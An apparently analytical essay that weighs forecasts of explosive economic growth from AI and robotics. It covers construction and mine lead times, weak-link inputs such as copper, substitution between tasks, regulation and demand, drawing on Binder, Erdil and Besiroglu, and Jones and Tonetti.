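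Real projects have different lead times, and this variation allows faster growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models an economy where some investment pays off almost at once and some only after a long wait. If the average wait is D years, the growth rate g satisfies g + Dg² = r. An average wait of 16 years then allows growth of 0.19 a year, a doubling time of 3.6 years instead of the 5.8 years if every project took 16 years, because quick projects can fund more projects while slow ones are still under way.

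In their main example, delays reduce growth to 62% of what it would otherwise be. They conclude that delays can safely be ignored because other parts of the calculation are more uncertain. That is reasonable if growth would otherwise be 0.79 a year. But they define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year, and delays would push an economy that would otherwise grow at 40% below that threshold.

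### Money waits for less time than projects take

The L in the equation is the capital lag, the average time that money and materials sit in a project before it produces anything. It is usually much shorter than the lead time. If a factory takes a year to build at a steady pace, the first materials sit for a year and the last for almost no time, so the capital lag is about six months.

Binder assumed a capital lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment, each of which makes up roughly half of all capital. Applying the delay equation to the two halves gives growth of about 0.65 a year. Binder got 0.59 because he also allowed for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. With the same allowances, growth would be 0.95 a year if plants ran every hour of the week, a doubling time of about nine months.

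A six-month lag for structures fits the 10–12 months that a new factory usually takes in China. Western projects often take two years, but doubling the lag for structures would lower growth only from 0.65 to about 0.56.

Waiting for a permit or a grid connection adds even less to the capital lag, because a developer usually spends little until it can build. If the economy grew predictably, companies could apply years ahead and have each approval when they needed it. The nearly five-year wait to connect a US power plant is therefore a bigger problem at the start of an unexpected boom than it would be later.

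### The first doubling suffers most

Binder also added delays to the model of how today's US economy would become a fast-growing one. The table shows how long the output of utilities, mostly electricity, would take to double at emergency utilisation if all new capital had the same delay.

| Share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above today's consumption | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
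| Half | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

In the first two rows, each month of delay adds a little over three months to the first doubling, probably because the build-out needs several rounds, each with its own delay. Machinery makers have to expand before they can equip more metal producers and power companies.

Construction delays lengthen later doublings less than the first. If the economy invests half its output, the second doubling takes 1.9 years with no delay, 2.3 years with a half-year delay and 2.6 years with a one-year delay. So in this model, construction time mostly postpones rapid growth and slows it only moderately afterwards.

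Binder thinks an overall delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for robot crews that build around the clock. The one-year column probably fits the first doubling better, when there would still be few robots and people would do much of the building.

Companies might also be slow to adopt the technology. Binder replies that this would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The reply is sound on whether rapid growth will ever happen, but a few years matter a great deal for predicting the number of robots in a particular year. If the fleet doubles every 1.2 years, starting three years later makes it almost six times smaller on any given date.

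### If mines take 16 years and nothing else waits

Mines are the hardest case because they take about 16 years on average from discovery to first output. The following example simply extends the delay equation and is not one of Binder's results. Suppose mines make up 4% of the capital a growing economy needs, which is roughly Binder's estimate of mining's share of the investment supply chain. Suppose also that a mine starts producing 16 years after its owner pays for it, while all other capital starts work at once.

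Mines that companies begin today must be large enough for the economy 16 years from now, which will be e^(16g) times as big. The output available for investment has to cover both kinds of capital:

r = g × (0.96 + 0.04 × e^(16g))

With r = 0.79, growth is about 0.25 a year and the doubling time is 2.8 years. The long lead time for an input that makes up only 4% of capital has cut growth by two-thirds. At that rate the economy grows about 55-fold in 16 years, so this year it has to pay for 55 times as much mining capacity as it opens. Future mines take up about 70% of all investment.

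This greatly overstates the harm, because the owner doesn't pay for the whole mine at discovery. Suppose a tenth of the money goes into exploration and studies, spread evenly over the 12 years that these stages take on average, and the rest into 2.3 years of construction. The average dollar is then spent two years before production starts, instead of 16.

| Assumption about mines | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
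|---|---|---|
| Owners pay the full cost 16 years ahead | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| A tenth goes into exploration and studies, the rest into construction | 0.44 | 1.6 years |
| The deposits are ready to build, so owners pay only for construction | 0.74 | 11 months |

The last row is the most relevant to deposits that companies have already found and studied. A stock of such deposits removes nearly all the loss, and companies that expected a boom could prepare more of them in advance. Preparing too many would cost fairly little, because drilling and studies cost far less than mines.

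None of these rates could last 16 years with today's methods, because there is far too little copper for a 55-fold expansion. But any change in methods that saves copper also reduces the number of new mines needed.

The equations describe an economy whose present size companies began planning for 16 years ago, so they don't apply to an unexpected surge in demand. In the first years of a surge, new ore can come only from expanded mines and projects already well advanced. Paying more can speed up some of these projects and make more scrap worth recycling, but it can't open a mine in that time on a deposit nobody has drilled. The lead time therefore limits the metal supply during those years, whatever share of the economy's capital is in mines.

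### When a small input can hold everything back

Binder argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. That is right when higher prices bring in more metal. But if supply can't grow for some years, a shortage could slow growth much more than mining's small share of output suggests, because a motor doesn't work without its copper windings, however little the copper costs.

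Economists call such inputs weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a growth model around them in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If σ is 0.3, a 10% rise in the relative price of an input reduces its relative use by about 3%. If σ is zero, producers need every input in fixed proportions.

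Their model implies a simple limit. Suppose one input has a share s of total cost and its supply stays fixed, while every other input becomes unlimited. Output can then rise by a factor of at most

(1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ))

For an input with a 1% share, such as mining, the limit varies enormously with σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Most that output can grow while the input stays fixed |
|---|---|
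| 0.1 | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 7.2 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |

The right value of σ depends on how much time producers have. A robot maker can't redesign its motors within a few weeks of a copper shortage, so σ would be close to zero at first. Over several years, power companies could switch cables to aluminium and manufacturers could change their designs. A metal shortage could therefore stop some industries from growing for a year or two and still allow several doublings over a decade. Binder also takes this longer view in an interview for Forethought, arguing that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier.

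Growth slows when an input is both hard to replace and slow to expand. Poor substitution alone isn't enough. In Binder's basic calculation, each product always needs the same mix of inputs, so one material can't replace another, but the economy could still double in about a year because every industry in the model can expand. Settling the dispute therefore requires evidence about both how easily inputs can be replaced and how fast their supply can grow.

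Erdil and Besiroglu think such an input is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They point out that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and at times reached 15%, so world growth of 30% would be only about twice China's best rate. This comparison is too favourable, because China could buy ore, oil and machinery from the rest of the world, while the world economy would have to produce all of them itself.

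### Work that only people can do

The same reasoning applies to tasks that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with σ at 0.3, output would rise by less than 20% if AI became infinitely productive at all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP. The remaining two-thirds of the economy would limit the gain.

That calculation assumes that everyone else's work stays the same. Binder replies that people could move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and allowing for this changes the result enormously. The table assumes that machines do 95% of tasks in unlimited quantities and people do the other 5%. The middle column uses Jones and Tonetti's formula. The last column uses Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, in which all the labour and other inputs from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones.

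| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rise in output if nobody moves | Rise in output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | almost none | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder estimates that production could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in 20, which matches the top of the last column. This estimate is therefore cautious about substitution between tasks, but optimistic about how easily people could change jobs. In the first year or two of automation, the economy would be closer to the middle column, since an office worker needs time to become an electrician. The last column would become more realistic as people retrained.

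Erdil and Besiroglu note that unlimited machine work is a convenient assumption. If AI increased the inputs to each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The number of robots and chips would then matter more than the last few tasks left to people. In their pessimistic case, people still do a quarter of all tasks and σ is one-third. Output would rise eightfold, which would count as explosive growth only if it took less than eight years.

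In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth, workers can move between tasks, but machines take over those tasks gradually. If machines keep improving as they have in US business generally, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all of industry improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, a doubling time of about seven years. Bayesian Investor's reply to Jones, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives 13% for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, a figure that may come from a later draft. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by 2040 because automation could come sooner than Jones assumes.

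The slower simulation depends on a shaky estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated each year, and they call the measurement "heroic". They find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at any given task. If companies automated tasks half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti also chose a low value, 0.3, for σ, which measures substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, though their range is for substitution between capital and labour.

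The two sides disagree much less about what would happen after full automation. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task, and in the fast simulation income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Binder's analysis begins after that point. Coey (2026) likewise attributes most of the gap between the forecasts to how seriously each side takes weak links, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

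They also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include looking after a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. All three count towards GDP, but only wiring is needed to build more factories. Binder forecasts physical output, which could grow just as fast if work such as childcare stayed entirely human. It would be a much more serious problem if robots couldn't repair furnaces or install cables.

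### Could governments or local people prevent it?

Governments might restrict growth even if it were physically possible, by limiting the training of AI, banning robots from certain jobs or refusing permits for mines and power lines. Binder expects such rules to slow growth but not stop it everywhere, because any place that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Factories could move from a US state that banned robots to one that didn't, and if the whole country banned them, China would gain a much larger industrial base.

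Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar view from history. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu think rules on AI would work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it, than like the rules that have held back nuclear power.

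The comparison with nuclear power seems better for mines, power stations and large factories. Unlike blueprints, which are easy to smuggle, a mine is easy to find and can open only where there is ore. The Resolution deposit, for example, is under Oak Flat. Competition between states can't change where the ore is, but it can make other countries more willing to open mines and persuade a government to override local opposition. Even then, the protests in Ecuador show that a government may back down after granting a licence.

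Competition also puts less pressure on governments if growth starts slowly. In an economy that doubles every year, a country that waits two years ends up with a quarter of its rival's production. If long delays stretch the doubling time to 5.8 years, the same wait leaves it with almost 80%. A government might accept that loss to protect a water supply or avoid an election defeat. Competition therefore puts less pressure on countries while they are deciding whether to allow rapid growth than it does once that growth has begun.

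Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth even if they lost the race to develop AI. A government that doesn't need local consent could open mines and power stations sooner, and one that can hold down consumption could invest more. But a country that relied on imported ore would still depend on what other countries allowed.

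Erdil and Besiroglu give each of four obstacles a 10–33% chance of blocking explosive growth: regulation, inputs that can't expand, slow automation, and difficulty making AI do what people want. If each chance were 20% and the obstacles were independent, the chance that at least one would block explosive growth would be 59%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles would tend to occur together, which makes the combined chance lower. Overall, they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work.

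### Would anyone want so much?

One of Binder's readers asked who would buy all the output of an economy that doubled every month, since nobody needs a new car every other day. People might also want some things only from other people. Many prefer a human therapist or teacher, and chess fans pay to watch human players even though computers play better.

Erdil and Besiroglu think this preference for human work is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They estimate that people would insist on human work for 5–10% of today's tasks, which would still allow output to grow more than a thousandfold. They get the thousandfold figure by assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7, meaning that people who couldn't get more human services would readily buy more goods instead. With σ at one-third, output could still grow 32- to 89-fold.

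Demand for ordinary goods is also large. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double at least three times before robots needed new uses. After that, growth might depend on governments competing for military power or on projects that few people want today.

If robots replaced most workers, however, wages might fall, and the people with the greatest needs would have little to spend. Demand would then depend on how governments shared the gains and on what robot owners chose to build. These owners could keep reinvesting in factories for a long time, but a factory earns nothing without customers. Private investors would therefore probably slow down sooner than a government preparing for war.

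Doubts about demand could also worsen metal shortages. Binder's transition model suggests that an economy would take roughly nine years to grow tenfold if it invested half its output and new capital had a half-year delay. A mine on a deposit found at the start would typically open about seven years after the economy reached that size. Investors who expected growth to level off at ten times today's output would have little reason to look for that deposit, since an economy that has stopped growing can meet much of its metal needs by recycling.
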